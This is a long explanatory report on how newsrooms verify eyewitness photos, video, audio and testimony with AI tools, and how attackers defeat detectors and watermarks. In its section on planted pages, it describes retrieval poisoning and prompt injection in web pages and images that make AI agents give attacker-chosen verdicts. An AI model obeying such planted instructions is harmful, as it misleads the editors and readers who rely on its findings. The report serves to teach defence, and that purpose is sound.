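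The most useful recent test, *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), compared models that judged a picture without tools with the same models running as agents, programs that choose their own next step. The agents could make up to 24 tool calls, including web searches, side-by-side comparisons with pictures they had found, and reverse image searches, which most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test could not run. The researchers blocked fact-checking sites, so the agents had to find other evidence, much as a newsroom must in the first hours after an event.

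The test had 1,527 images. Of these, 377 showed true situations and 1,150 showed something false, such as an event that never happened or a real event with a detail changed. The last column of the table is the share of all images for which the model gave both the right verdict and enough evidence to support it.

| Model | Search tools | True scenes accepted | False scenes rejected | Right, with enough evidence |
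|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 80% | 72% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 84% | 72% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | No | 72% | 80% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Yes | 84% | 79% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 29% | 97% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 30% | 95% | 33% |

Searching hardly changed how often GPT-5.5 was right. These results imply that it judged 1,130 images correctly without tools and 1,149 with them. But the number of right verdicts with enough evidence rose from 56 to 771. Some of that gain is automatic, because a model that can't search has little to cite. Still, evidence is what a verifier needs most, because a person can't check a bare verdict. Even with the tools, about a third of GPT-5.5's right verdicts lacked enough evidence.

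Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that dismissed the market fire, rejected about 70% of the true scenes with or without search. A newsroom that used it to screen eyewitness pictures would discard most of its real evidence. If 50 of 1,000 pictures showed something untrue, even GPT-5.5, at its test rates, would wrongly reject about 154 true pictures and correctly reject only 36 untrue ones. But a newsroom's pictures would differ from the test set, which included many images made to contain a particular error.

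Two features of the test limit what it can show about eyewitness media. Wang and colleagues asked whether the situation in the picture was true, not whether a camera had recorded it, so an AI-generated image of a real, documented event counts as a true scene. An editor could still be deceived into publishing that image as a witness's photograph. They also used Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the tested models, to judge whether each answer and its evidence were good enough.

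The search tools did help a smaller model that the team had trained for the task. Its share of answers that were both correct and backed by enough evidence fell from 52% to 40% without image search, and to 36% without web search. The agent's final report also has to cite entries from a log of its tool calls, so a reader can check whether it ran a reverse image search. That check would have immediately exposed Copilot's report on the Myanmar photograph.

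Reliance on a text description is therefore the failure that developers have done most to reduce. The remedy is to give the model a real image search and keep a record of it. The other failures persist in at least some products. Models from 2026 still called real footage AI-generated, gave precise but false origins, and treated evidence that an event happened as proof that a picture of it was genuine. Grok was still making the last of these mistakes in September.

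### Asking for clues

Professional image verifiers do use chatbots, but mostly for a narrower purpose. Foeke Postma, the Bellingcat researcher behind its geolocation tests, told Columbia Journalism Review, "I use it as a very specific tool." It helps him interpret details he might not recognise at once and would otherwise have to look up one at a time.

Chatbots can also read text that a person might give up on. Most of the models in the Tow Center's test made out blurred signs in a photograph of a protest in Los Angeles, which led them to the exact location. This help matters most for pictures that a witness has just taken and nobody has published. A wrong reading does little harm, because anyone can check the street name and the surrounding buildings on a map.

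Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, calls the model's reasoning "just a first draft", valuable for providing "a place or a clue you can go verify". Indicator's *How good are generalist AI tools at identifying public figures in videos* argues that such tools should in principle be a great help to fact-checkers, but in practice they can "badly bungle image searches".

Alex Mahadevan, who directs the Poynter Institute's MediaWise project, told Factnameh that people should give chatbots narrow requests about what is visible, such as "Describe only what you can see" or "Read any visible text". He also suggests asking which details are too blurred to identify and what would need confirming elsewhere. He advises against asking "Is this real?" because it pushes the model to guess at things the image doesn't show.

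Mahadevan thinks the wording of a question can also steer how Grok describes what it is shown, which may be why it gave different answers in different languages. When asked in English about an AI-generated video of missiles raining down, Grok described real Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date, but when asked in Arabic, it linked the video to Gaza.

For the video from Minab, a reporter following this advice would have asked the chatbot about any writing on the walls, the shape of the building and the kinds of vehicle in the street, then checked the answers against the footage before searching a map. The reporter would still need to know which details are worth pursuing. Caulfield warns that people without some expertise can't tell which of a chatbot's answers are useful and which are made up.

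## Checking witnesses and their testimony

A person's account of what happened is harder to check than a clue about a building, which an editor can compare with a map. With an account, the editor has to establish whether a real person is speaking, whether they are who they claim to be, whether they were there, and whether what they say is true.

In December 2024, days after the fall of the Assad government in Syria, a CNN team filmed a man under a blanket in a locked cell in Damascus. He said he was a civilian from Homs. CNN later reported that he had been a lieutenant in air force intelligence. The footage showed a real man in a cell, but he was not who he claimed to be. Facial recognition software helped establish his identity, but only after a resident of Homs supplied a photograph of him in uniform.

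| Question | What software can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a real person? | Look for signs of synthesis in a voice or a live video | A real person may be lying |
| Is it the person claimed? | Compare the voice or face with a trusted sample | A good clone may match, and most witnesses have no sample on file |
| Were they there? | Check the place and time of files they supply | Someone else may have made the files |
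| Is the account true? | Nothing reliable | Everything |

### Detecting a synthetic voice

Voice detectors learn from recordings labelled as real or synthetic. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) examined which parts of a recording most influenced three detectors. One relied mainly on the gaps in speech and often treated unusually clean silence, or an abrupt change in background noise, as a sign of a fake. Fakes with convincing breathing could pass as real. All three detectors misclassified damage from heavy compression as signs of synthesis, so a real voice message that has passed through several apps may be flagged as fake.

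The best commercial detectors now make very few mistakes on clean English audio. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* uses 4,524 short clips, half of them real. By late October 2026, 13 of 28 systems were at least 95% accurate, and the two leaders, both from Neural Defend, made three errors each, according to the company's own report (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026, *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*). Some well-known products did much worse. Reality Defender wrongly flagged 53.7% of the real clips it accepted for analysis, and Hive missed 30.5% of the fakes.

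The labels are private, but the real clips come from three public collections of read speech, and developers may have used those collections for training. Podonos has prepared telephone versions of the clips but has published no results for them.

For *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers had 80 people act out genuine and fraudulent phone calls to a bank on their own devices. With false alarms held at 1%, the best overall system caught 88.2% of fakes fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. It had been trained partly on thousands of fakes recorded over real phone calls. Systems trained only on the usual research datasets did much worse.

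Most other studies report an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where false alarms and misses are equally common. Guessing gives 50%. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) found that phone-type compression raised a simple detector's equal error rate from 9.5% to 23.5%. *SENTRY* (2026) reports only 5.05% at telephone quality, but the fakes came from a 2019 collection.

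Background noise tends to cause false alarms. In *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (Sen, Luqman and Chattopadhyay, 2025), detectors often classified noisy genuine speech as fake. Retraining on noisy recordings cut the equal error rate by 10 to 15 percentage points when the noise was anywhere from moderate to as loud as the voice. Real conversation doesn't always cause false alarms. In *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2026), two detectors flagged under 2% of the seconds in 40 one-minute excerpts from real meetings as fake, though they missed many short fake segments from an unfamiliar generator.

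Detectors perform poorly outside English. In *HISPASpoof* (2025), a simple detector trained on English had an equal error rate of 3.6% on English and about 43% on Spanish. For *ML-ITW* (2026), Li, Xue and colleagues collected clips of public figures in 14 languages from seven social media platforms. One detector's equal error rate rose from 0.15% on a standard English test to 49.4% on these clips. Training it on recordings of celebrities lowered the rate to 27.7%, still far too high for a newsroom.

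No language was easy for every audio deepfake detector. One had an error rate of 4.7% on Hungarian and 53.9% on Ukrainian, and another had 1.4% on Hebrew and 80.4% on French, although some languages had few clips. These were research models, so a commercial product might do better, but an editor should ask its maker for results in the witness's language. False alarms can also depend on the speaker's gender. Two detectors in *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) flagged women's genuine speech as fake about five or six percentage points more often than men's.

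Listening to a recording gives an editor only a weak second check on whether it is genuine. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, analysed 35,532 judgements by 1,768 players of an online listening game. The players recognised 71.2% of fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 study, but accepted only 64.1% of genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. People have apparently become more suspicious without getting better at spotting fakes.

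### Matching a voice to a person

If a newsroom has a trusted recording of the person, it can ask whether the two voices match. Forensic examiners express the answer as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(the observed similarity | same speaker) / P(the observed similarity | different speakers)

A ratio above 1 supports the conclusion that the speaker is the same. But neither the numerator nor the denominator accounts for a machine imitating the speaker, so a good voice clone can score as a match.

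Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, tested this with a practising examiner in the Czech Republic. Four genuine recordings had ratios from 3.1 to 388. Four clones made with a 2024 version of the commercial service ElevenLabs each needed about three minutes of the person's speech. Two of them had ratios of 14.9 and 32.7, and the examiner did not flag either as possibly synthetic, despite being told to consider that possibility.

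In a separate listening task, this examiner accepted all 16 genuine Czech sentences but detected only four of the 16 sentences from the fully cloned ElevenLabs recordings. A second examiner detected all 16 but also called 11 of the genuine sentences synthetic. Two examiners are too few to show how common such errors are, but the study shows that a voice match doesn't rule out a clone.

### Checking a live video call

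A face-swap program can replace a caller's face in real time and feed the result into a video call as if it came from the camera. Live video checks are designed to expose this by having the caller perform random actions, such as turning the head or covering an eye, while a detector scores the frames. A prerecorded video can't follow the instructions, but a live face swap can because a real person is moving underneath. The check therefore depends on the false face showing faults in unusual positions.

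In *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), Firc, Drtil and colleagues ran 108 sessions with six volunteers and two face-swap programs. Their system accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). The detector's AUC rose from 0.878 when people held still to 0.988 when they moved.

Some actions helped more than others, and covering part of the face made one program's fakes harder to detect. It lowered the AUC from 0.910 to 0.840, probably because that program preserves objects in front of the face. A reporter who relies on the familiar test of a hand across the face could therefore be fooled. The volunteers sat in daylight with good webcams, so a witness on a poor mobile connection would probably cause more false alarms.

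An alternative is to track where the caller looks during the conversation. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports 82.5% accuracy but warns that the method may misclassify people with a squint or other differences in gaze.

### Testimony that changes in transcription

Transcription software can change what a genuine witness said. In 2024, Allison Koenecke and colleagues published a study that tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research archive on the language disorder aphasia. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) summarises the study as finding that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or a false association. Inventions were more common when speakers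 paused for longer, as a witness in shock might.

Another 2024 study, *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?*, found invented sentences in four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one, a woman was describing her mother's death, and Whisper added a line about "my wife, whom I loved so much".

Newer speech recognition models produce less invented content on standard tests. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) found invented content in 0.014% of English samples for four recent models, but in 0.3% to 0.4% of samples that mixed languages. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found rates of up to 20% for two other models on noisier phone conversations. The two studies define invented content differently, so only the direction of the difference between their rates is reliable.

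In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people label words that seven models invented when transcribing difficult clips from company earnings calls. The most common inventions were short phrases such as "thank you", "okay" and "yes". An extra "yes" after a reporter's question could make silence look like confirmation. Many of the same phrases appeared in the output of all seven models, so comparing the transcript with one from a second program may not expose the error.

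Transcription systems make ordinary mistakes far more often than they invent words. The usual measure, word error rate, counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. It gives a missing "not" the same weight as a missing "the". According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), the best system has an error rate of about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech. In background noise, the ten best systems in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) had rates between 12% and 20%. At a 10% error rate, the transcript of a ten-minute interview of 1,500 words contains about 150 errors.

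A speaker's accent still affects how well software transcribes testimony. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) compares speech models in order of release and describes lasting gaps between standard and minority varieties of English. In some other languages, programs may also transcribe speech in the wrong script. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven live transcription systems on English and seven other languages in October and November 2026. It cites earlier work in which wrong-script text caused most of Whisper's failures in three of four South Asian languages.

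Two of their own results are relevant to witnesses. Someone hiding from a gunman may whisper. Zoom's system and both of AssemblyAI's left out more than a quarter of whispered words, although they did well on normal speech. People under stress may also switch languages. When the user selected only English, three systems lost the non-English part of 86% to 99% of two-language recordings. Selecting both languages reduced this to between 33% and 46%. An editor reading the English transcript might not know anything was missing.

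The transcription program with the fewest errors can be the wrong choice for recording testimony. Google's Gemini had the lowest error rate on clearly spoken English, 3.9%, in a mode that removes hesitations and false starts. Mansoor and colleagues counted errors against what the speaker meant to write, which is a suitable standard for dictating an email. But if a witness says nine o'clock and then corrects it to ten, an interviewer has reason to ask about the time, and a transcript made in this mode may leave the correction out.

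Translation can remove evidence of whether a witness saw an event. Turkish verbs, for example, have one past ending for events the speaker witnessed and another for events they learned of indirectly, and an English translation can easily lose this distinction. Someone fluent in the language should listen to the original recording before a newsroom publishes an important quotation.

### Judging whether someone is lying

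Some developers have tried to answer the fourth question directly by training software to recognise lies from a person's face, voice or words. People are poor at this. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled experiments in which more than 24,000 people had judged whether others were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

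DePaulo and colleagues reviewed 158 possible signs of lying and found that many had little or no link to it. Avoiding eye contact, for example, had almost none. Fear and mental effort can change a person's voice or face, but an honest witness may be frightened, and a practised liar may be calm. A model can learn only patterns that are present in its examples, and researchers have found no physical sign that reliably distinguishes lying from telling the truth.

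Training examples are a further problem, because someone has to know which speakers were lying. A 2015 study trained models on 121 clips from real trials and reached 60% to 75% accuracy. It labelled many of the clips as truthful or deceptive based on the verdicts, so the models were partly learning to predict whom the courts had believed.

Models that analyse wording have done slightly better. In a 2021 experiment, Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere collected true and false statements from 1,640 people describing their plans, and a model classified 69% correctly. When people could overrule the model, accuracy fell to chance. If 50 of 1,000 witnesses were lying and the model classified 69% of each group correctly, it would flag about 35 liars and 295 honest people.

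General-purpose AI has not solved the problem of detecting lies. In 2025 David Markowitz and Timothy Levine reported tests in which AI judges correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of true statements. At those rates, a newsroom that relied on such a judge would reject about four in five honest witnesses. If half the statements were lies, the judge would be right about 53% of the time.

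Even a perfect lie detector would not establish that an account was true, because a witness can sincerely mistake a firework for a gunshot.

### Invented witnesses and experts

Hoaxers were inventing witnesses long before they could use AI to do it. In 2011 news organisations quoted the author of *A Gay Girl in Damascus*, a blog supposedly by Amina, a Syrian-American woman living through the uprising. The writer was an American man studying in Edinburgh, and the photographs showed a woman in London who had nothing to do with the blog. Journalists had corresponded with "Amina" by email, but none had met her.

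AI has made it easier to write convincing text for such a person. In 2025 *Wired* published an article by a freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard about couples who married inside the game *Minecraft*. The magazine later withdrew it and concluded that the writer had used AI to invent the story. One of the people quoted, a wedding officiant in Chicago, appeared not to exist. *Wired* had run the text through two AI detection tools, and both rated it as probably written by a human. The editors had become suspicious when the writer could not provide the details needed for the payment system. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reported that other outlets had also removed articles under the same name.

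Press Gazette also investigated experts widely quoted in the British press, including a supposed Oxford-educated psychologist whose identity it could not confirm. An invented expert can do more damage than an invented bystander, because reporters use experts to check what other people say. Schellmann and colleagues warn that AI can now produce a functional website and false organisational records at very little cost. A biography on an institute's site is therefore poor evidence that either the expert or the institute exists.

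### What a newsroom can still check

The most useful questions are about things that only someone present could know and that the newsroom can confirm elsewhere. A reporter might ask what was opposite the door or which way the crowd ran, then compare the answer with satellite imagery or unpublished footage. It is best to ask before showing the witness any pictures, which can give away the answer or alter the person's memory. Honest people also misremember times and distances, so one wrong detail is a reason to ask more questions, not proof that the witness is lying.

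A witness who filmed the event can usually send the original file, and often the clips from just before and after it, which a person who copied a video from social media won't have. The newsroom should arrange a safe way to send these files, because their metadata can reveal where the witness was.

A live call is still worthwhile even though software can fake a face or a voice. The reporter can ask the person to show the street from a window, and the newsroom can compare the view with a map. For an expert, it is safer to find the university's or hospital's main number independently and ask to be put through, because an impostor could put their own number in an email.

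WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* advises people to cross-reference content and verify sources before using detection tools. Other witnesses can help with this, provided they are independent. Two people who read the same post may repeat the same mistake, and one hoaxer can run several accounts, so a reporter needs to ask each witness how they know what they claim.

These methods can work even when the person is real and willing to meet. In 2017 a woman told *The Washington Post* that Roy Moore, a Senate candidate in Alabama, had made her pregnant when she was a teenager. She would have passed any test for a synthetic voice or face. Reporters found inconsistencies in her story, and a researcher found a fundraising page in her name about taking a job to fight the "liberal" media. Reporters later saw her enter the offices of Project Veritas, a group that runs undercover operations against news organisations.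 The newspaper did not publish her accusation as fact.

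## Deliberate attempts to mislead the checks

Most of the errors described so far were accidental, such as those caused when a platform compressed a picture or a chatbot guessed. Someone who knows how newsrooms check their material can cause the same errors on purpose. Some attackers want a fake to pass as real, as with the AI-made pictures from the agency SalamPix that fooled DW and other news organisations. Others want people to dismiss a genuine record, so they can try to make a check raise a false alarm or simply call the record fake.

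### What an attacker can reach

How much an attacker can do depends mainly on what they have to work with.

| What the attacker has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Only the picture | Crop, compress or redraw it in the hope that the traces disappear |
| Many pictures with the same watermark | Learn the mark's pattern and copy it |
| Other detectors to practise on | Find changes that mislead those detectors and may also mislead the newsroom's |
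| The detector's answers | Submit altered copies until one passes |
| A complete copy of the detector | Calculate the most damaging change directly |
| Web pages that a search tool will read | Plant false evidence or instructions |

Gowal and colleagues write that no watermark can be perfectly secure. With SynthID, they aimed to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they could. That is easier when outsiders can't use the detector. Now that Google's detector is open to everyone, a forger can check whether a fake still has its watermark before sending it to a newsroom.

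### Small pixel changes

A classifier's score depends on thousands of pixels, so a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the result. Random changes mostly cancel out. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can instead calculate whether to make each pixel slightly lighter or darker. In mathematical terms, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises

ℓ(g(x + δ), y), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

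Here x is the picture, g(x + δ) is the classifier's score for the altered copy, y is the correct label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The attack adjusts the picture to increase this penalty, while training adjusts the network to reduce it.

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, altered images to fool seven detectors, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. With full access to a detector, they reduced its AUC to 0.05 or less in every case, so it nearly always rated genuine photographs more likely than fakes to be AI-made. They altered both the genuine photographs and the fakes, so the same method that hides a fake can make a real photograph look AI-made.

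A newsroom's detector is usually a commercial product that outsiders can't copy, so the team also calculated changes using six of the detectors and tested them on the seventh. The AUC still fell to between 0.02 and 0.36, depending on which detector was left out. Random noise of the same strength lowered it far less. Five newer detectors not used in the calculations lost between 20% and 81% of their AUC.

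The team also tested 50 altered AI images on two commercial services. Sightengine recognised 66% of the originals but none of the altered copies, while Hive's rate fell from 60% to 44%. Fifty images are too few for a precise rate, and they were small crops saved without the compression that a social media platform would add.

Compression sometimes weakens the attack. At a common JPEG setting, the loss of AUC shrank from 86.5% to 45.2% in one detector, but only from 87% to 83.2% in another. With the stronger changes, the altered pictures' structural similarity to the originals averaged 0.63, where 1 means identical, and Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call the changes imperceptible. Halving the permitted change raised the similarity to 0.85 and still left every detector with an AUC below 0.5 when the team had developed the attack on the other six.

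Other detectors pass a picture through an AI model that compresses and rebuilds it, then measure how much the result differs from the original. AI-made pictures tend to change less than photographs do. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) made fakes pass as real by increasing this difference with changes they describe as imperceptible. The altered images also misled other detectors of the same type, and the attack still worked after the kind of degradation pictures undergo online. Using two such detectors therefore gives a newsroom little protection against a fake prepared for one of them.

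Some attackers don't need to calculate anything. Pirogov and Artemev describe fraudsters who run face swaps through photo-enhancement software, which smooths the skin and corrects the lighting, removing small flaws that a detector might have used.

### Weakening a watermark

The most successful way to remove a watermark is to have another AI model redraw the picture. The new version keeps the people and buildings, but nothing requires the model to reproduce the faint pattern that made up the watermark.

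Cao, Li and colleagues (*MarkNull*, 2026) tested nine methods for removing watermarks, including two of their own, on 20 images marked with SynthID. Google's Gemini found no watermark in any of the images after eight of the methods, while the ninth removed none. The team's own methods needed only a public image generator, with no knowledge of how the watermark worked and no access to its detector. The faster one took half a second per image on a data-centre chip.

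A perfect score on 20 images doesn't show that a method always works, since one that works 86% of the time would have about a 5% chance of achieving it. The team also had to rely on Gemini, which has misreported SynthID results before, but its mistakes are unlikely to explain eight perfect scores beside one complete failure. University of Waterloo's earlier *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* also reports that a method called UnMarker succeeded more than half the time on images from several AI models, including SynthID's. UnMarker was slow, taking more than 700 seconds per image in Cao and colleagues' comparison.

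Removing a watermark lowers image quality. Researchers often measure the loss as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, where a higher number means that two images are closer. Above about 30, people generally can't see a difference. Cao and colleagues' images averaged 25.4 at a mild setting that still removed every SynthID mark. Someone comparing the two versions might notice a change, but an editor never sees the marked version and so can't make the comparison.

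Some watermarks were harder to remove. Tree-Ring, a research scheme, hides its pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts. Its detector still found the mark in 43% of images after the team's main attack.

Adding a second watermark can also erase the first. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) explains that adding a watermark and removing one are almost the same problem, because both require a small change to the picture that shifts a detector's score. The attacker needs only a program that adds watermarks of the right kind. Whoever marks the picture last can then plausibly claim to have made it.

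Even cropping an image may be enough to defeat some AI detectors. According to the EBU, a Reuters analysis in July 2026 found that Meta's detector missed some cropped images made with Meta's own AI. Meta replied that its tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal it looks for. An editor can't tell whether somebody cropped a picture to hide its origin or to fit a phone screen.

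### Copying a mark onto a real photograph

A forged watermark could be worse for eyewitness media, because a watermark detector's strongest result, finding a watermark, then counts as evidence against a genuine picture.

Dong, Shuai and colleagues (2025) showed in *WMCopier* that the watermark Amazon was using in its Titan image generator could be forged. They generated 5,000 images with Titan and trained their own model on them. Every image contained the watermark, so the model learned to produce it too. They then had the model partly redraw pictures that Titan had not made, which added the watermark while leaving the scene almost unchanged.

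The team submitted 400 of these forgeries to Amazon's public detector, 300 of them made from photographs in standard research collections. The detector reported a Titan watermark in 399, mostly at its highest confidence level. The forged pictures had an average PSNR of about 32, above the level at which people notice a difference. An older method, which estimates the watermark by averaging many images, had succeeded only 28% to 42% of the time on the same sets and damaged the pictures more.

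The researchers assumed an attacker who knows nothing about Amazon's method and cannot add its watermark to pictures of the attacker's choice. The training images would not cost much. Dong and colleagues estimate about $800 for 20,000, which makes 5,000 about $200.

The team reported the problem to Amazon, which released an update on 28 March 2025 to make detection more robust. The 399 successes therefore apply to the earlier system. The team couldn't test Google's watermark because its detector was closed at the time.

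*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) describes an attack that needs only one watermarked image. The attack uses a model trained to recognise the unnatural patterns that watermarks tend to leave, and it can remove the watermark or transfer it to another picture.

An attacker may not need to forge a watermark, since a trivial AI edit can give a real photograph a genuine one. In either case, the best answer to the accusation that the photograph is AI-generated is the unmarked original from the witness's camera.

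### What the defences cost

Developers can make a detector harder to fool through adversarial training, in which a program keeps generating misleading changes and the detector learns to give the right answer despite them. Gowal and colleagues warn that protecting against many kinds of attack either lowers performance or requires a more visible watermark. Adversarial training also works best against the attacks that the developers included. Google had prepared SynthID for weak redrawing attacks based on variational autoencoders, simple models that compress and rebuild an image, and the only attack that failed in Cao and colleagues' test was of this type.

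Query limits slow down anyone who submits version after version of a fake, but they also slow down honest users, especially large news agencies. They don't protect against attacks like those of Cao and Dong, who used the target's detector only to measure their success.

Another defence ties the watermark to the picture. SynthID's training discourages watermarks that still work when moved to another image, and *MetaSeal* (2025) proposes a watermark that contains a cryptographic check on the picture's content. If someone copies that watermark to a different picture, the check should fail. But the single-image attack was designed partly with content-dependent watermarks in mind, so this defence needs testing against it.

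A generator can also vary its hidden message to make forgery harder. When Dong and colleagues had a watermarking program choose at random from 100 messages, their forgeries succeeded between 73% and 78% of the time. Collecting 20,000 marked images instead of 5,000 brought the rate back above 92%, so the defence mainly increased the number of images an attacker needs. The attack succeeded no more often than chance against the Tree-Ring watermark, but a company can add that kind of mark only while generating an image, and few had deployed one by 2025.

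Google has also explored storing a fingerprint of each image that its AI makes. A detector could require both a watermark and a matching fingerprint before attributing a picture to Google's AI. A witness's photograph with a forged watermark would fail the fingerprint check, because Google's AI never generated it. However, the fingerprints take up storage, and a larger collection produces more false matches. If Google deletes old fingerprints to limit these problems, the detector can no longer confirm that older images came from Google's AI.

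Combining a watermark with a signed record helps in a similar way. Suppose a photograph has an AI watermark but also a valid signed record from a camera, with no AI edits listed. That conflict gives an editor a specific reason to suspect that the watermark was forged. An attacker can delete the record but can't forge a new one without a trusted key or a flaw like Nikon's. The combination protects only the few witnesses whose cameras sign their photos, and it carries the same risk to sources as any signed record.

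A company can improve its watermark detector at any time, but it can't change the watermarks in pictures people have already downloaded. Gowal and colleagues point out that the detector has to keep recognising old versions of the mark, whatever their weaknesses.

### Planted pages and hidden instructions

If an AI agent searches the web for evidence, someone can mislead it by publishing pages that repeat a false caption, without altering the picture.

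*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how few false texts it might take to mislead a language model that searches a collection of documents before answering. The researchers chose questions and wrong answers, then added five false texts per question to a collection of millions. The model gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. Five texts were enough because the model reads only the few results that best match the question, and the researchers had written theirs to match. The open web is harder to manipulate because search engines also consider a site's reputation, but there may be very few competing pages about an explosion that happened ten minutes ago.

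Evidence from real chatbots is mixed. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found false claims in only 5% of answers from four chatbots, and references to Pravda sites in 8%. The difference is probably due in part to the questions, because some of NewsGuard's imitated a user who wanted the false story. Alyukov and colleagues also found that the references appeared mainly where reputable sources had published little, and they attribute them more to that shortage than to successful manipulation. This is only partly reassuring for a newsroom, because reputable sources have also published little in the first hours of a local event.

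A page can also contain instructions for the agent, such as a hidden command to report that a video is authentic. This is called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text, and may follow a command from either. In August 2025 Anthropic tested its browser agent on 123 such attacks, of which 23.6% succeeded without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November it put the rate at about 1% for a newer model. Those tests mostly concerned harmful actions, such as deleting emails, and a false verdict on a photograph may be harder for a safeguard to recognise.

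An instruction meant to mislead the model can be in the picture itself. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, put text into medical images to make chatbots overlook signs of disease. They made 594 attempts on four models, and all four were vulnerable, even to text a person would be unlikely to notice. A hoaxer could try the same with a photograph of a riot. The usual defences are to have the model treat everything it reads as evidence, never as a command, and to prevent it from publishing or sending anything. These reduce the harm but don't guarantee a correct verdict, so an editor still has to check who published the pages an agent cites, and when.

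### The liar's dividend

The easiest attack is to dismiss real evidence as fake, which requires no access to the evidence or the tools used to check it. This gets easier as fakes become more convincing, an advantage that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend" in 2018.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments on whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals. More than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. In some responses, the politician falsely dismissed the story by suggesting that nobody could know what was true. In others, the politician blamed opponents and appealed to supporters' loyalty. When the scandal was reported in text, both approaches raised support for the politician more than an apology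 or silence did. The denials had little effect when participants saw video of the scandal.

This suggests that footage is harder to deny than a written report. But the experiments predate today's video generators, and people may since have become more willing to doubt what they see, just as players of the online listening game came to doubt genuine voices. The experiments also measured support for American politicians, not belief in a stranger's video of an air strike.

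Recent wars offer many examples of the second kind. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how some opposition accounts in the diaspora immediately called the photograph of the graves in Minab AI-generated when Iran's foreign minister posted it. Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that people had dismissed verified images of the school's victims because "the lighting is too good", without using any forensic method. Detection tools can lend such claims authority. According to Blachez and colleagues, Hive's score did so for the rumours about Netanyahu's café video.

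Accusers can also manufacture evidence that real images are fake. In April 2024 somebody used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The altered version circulated as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were fake. An investigator, Tal Hagin, traced it to the original, but the altered copy kept spreading. A detector that correctly flagged the copy would have helped the accusers.

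Sometimes people are sincerely suspicious of a video but question the wrong thing about it. In May 2025 a video showed people cheering as they queued for food at an aid site in Rafah run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a group backed by the United States and Israel. Critics called it AI-generated, but the forensic expert Hany Farid found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot regard the footage as real but its message, that Palestinians welcomed the foundation, as propaganda. By calling the video fake, the critics gave the foundation's defenders an easy claim to refute.

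### The crowd in Enghelab Square

On 9 March 2026, Arash Khamooshi photographed a huge crowd in Enghelab Square, Tehran, for *The New York Times*. The crowd was celebrating the choice of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader. An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute posted an analysis that claimed to find digital manipulation. TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* lists the supposed signs as uniform noise across the crowd, unusually clean values around the fountain, and flags spaced evenly enough to suggest copying and pasting. Conservative accounts spread the claim, and some added that the photograph was from 2020.

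*The New York Times* replied two days later that the picture was genuine and that the analysis had used a reposted copy. Compression can make the texture of a dense crowd look more uniform, so the analysis may have measured changes made to the file after publication. The newspaper had an interest in defending its own photograph, but PolitiFact (2026) also found the picture authentic.

The accusation that the crowd was invented looked more careful than a complaint about lighting because it was based on measurable features of the image. Readers had no easy way to know that measuring those features in a reposted copy was a mistake. Examining the photographer's original file would remove the effects of reposting, and other people's pictures from the square could help show whether the crowd was real.

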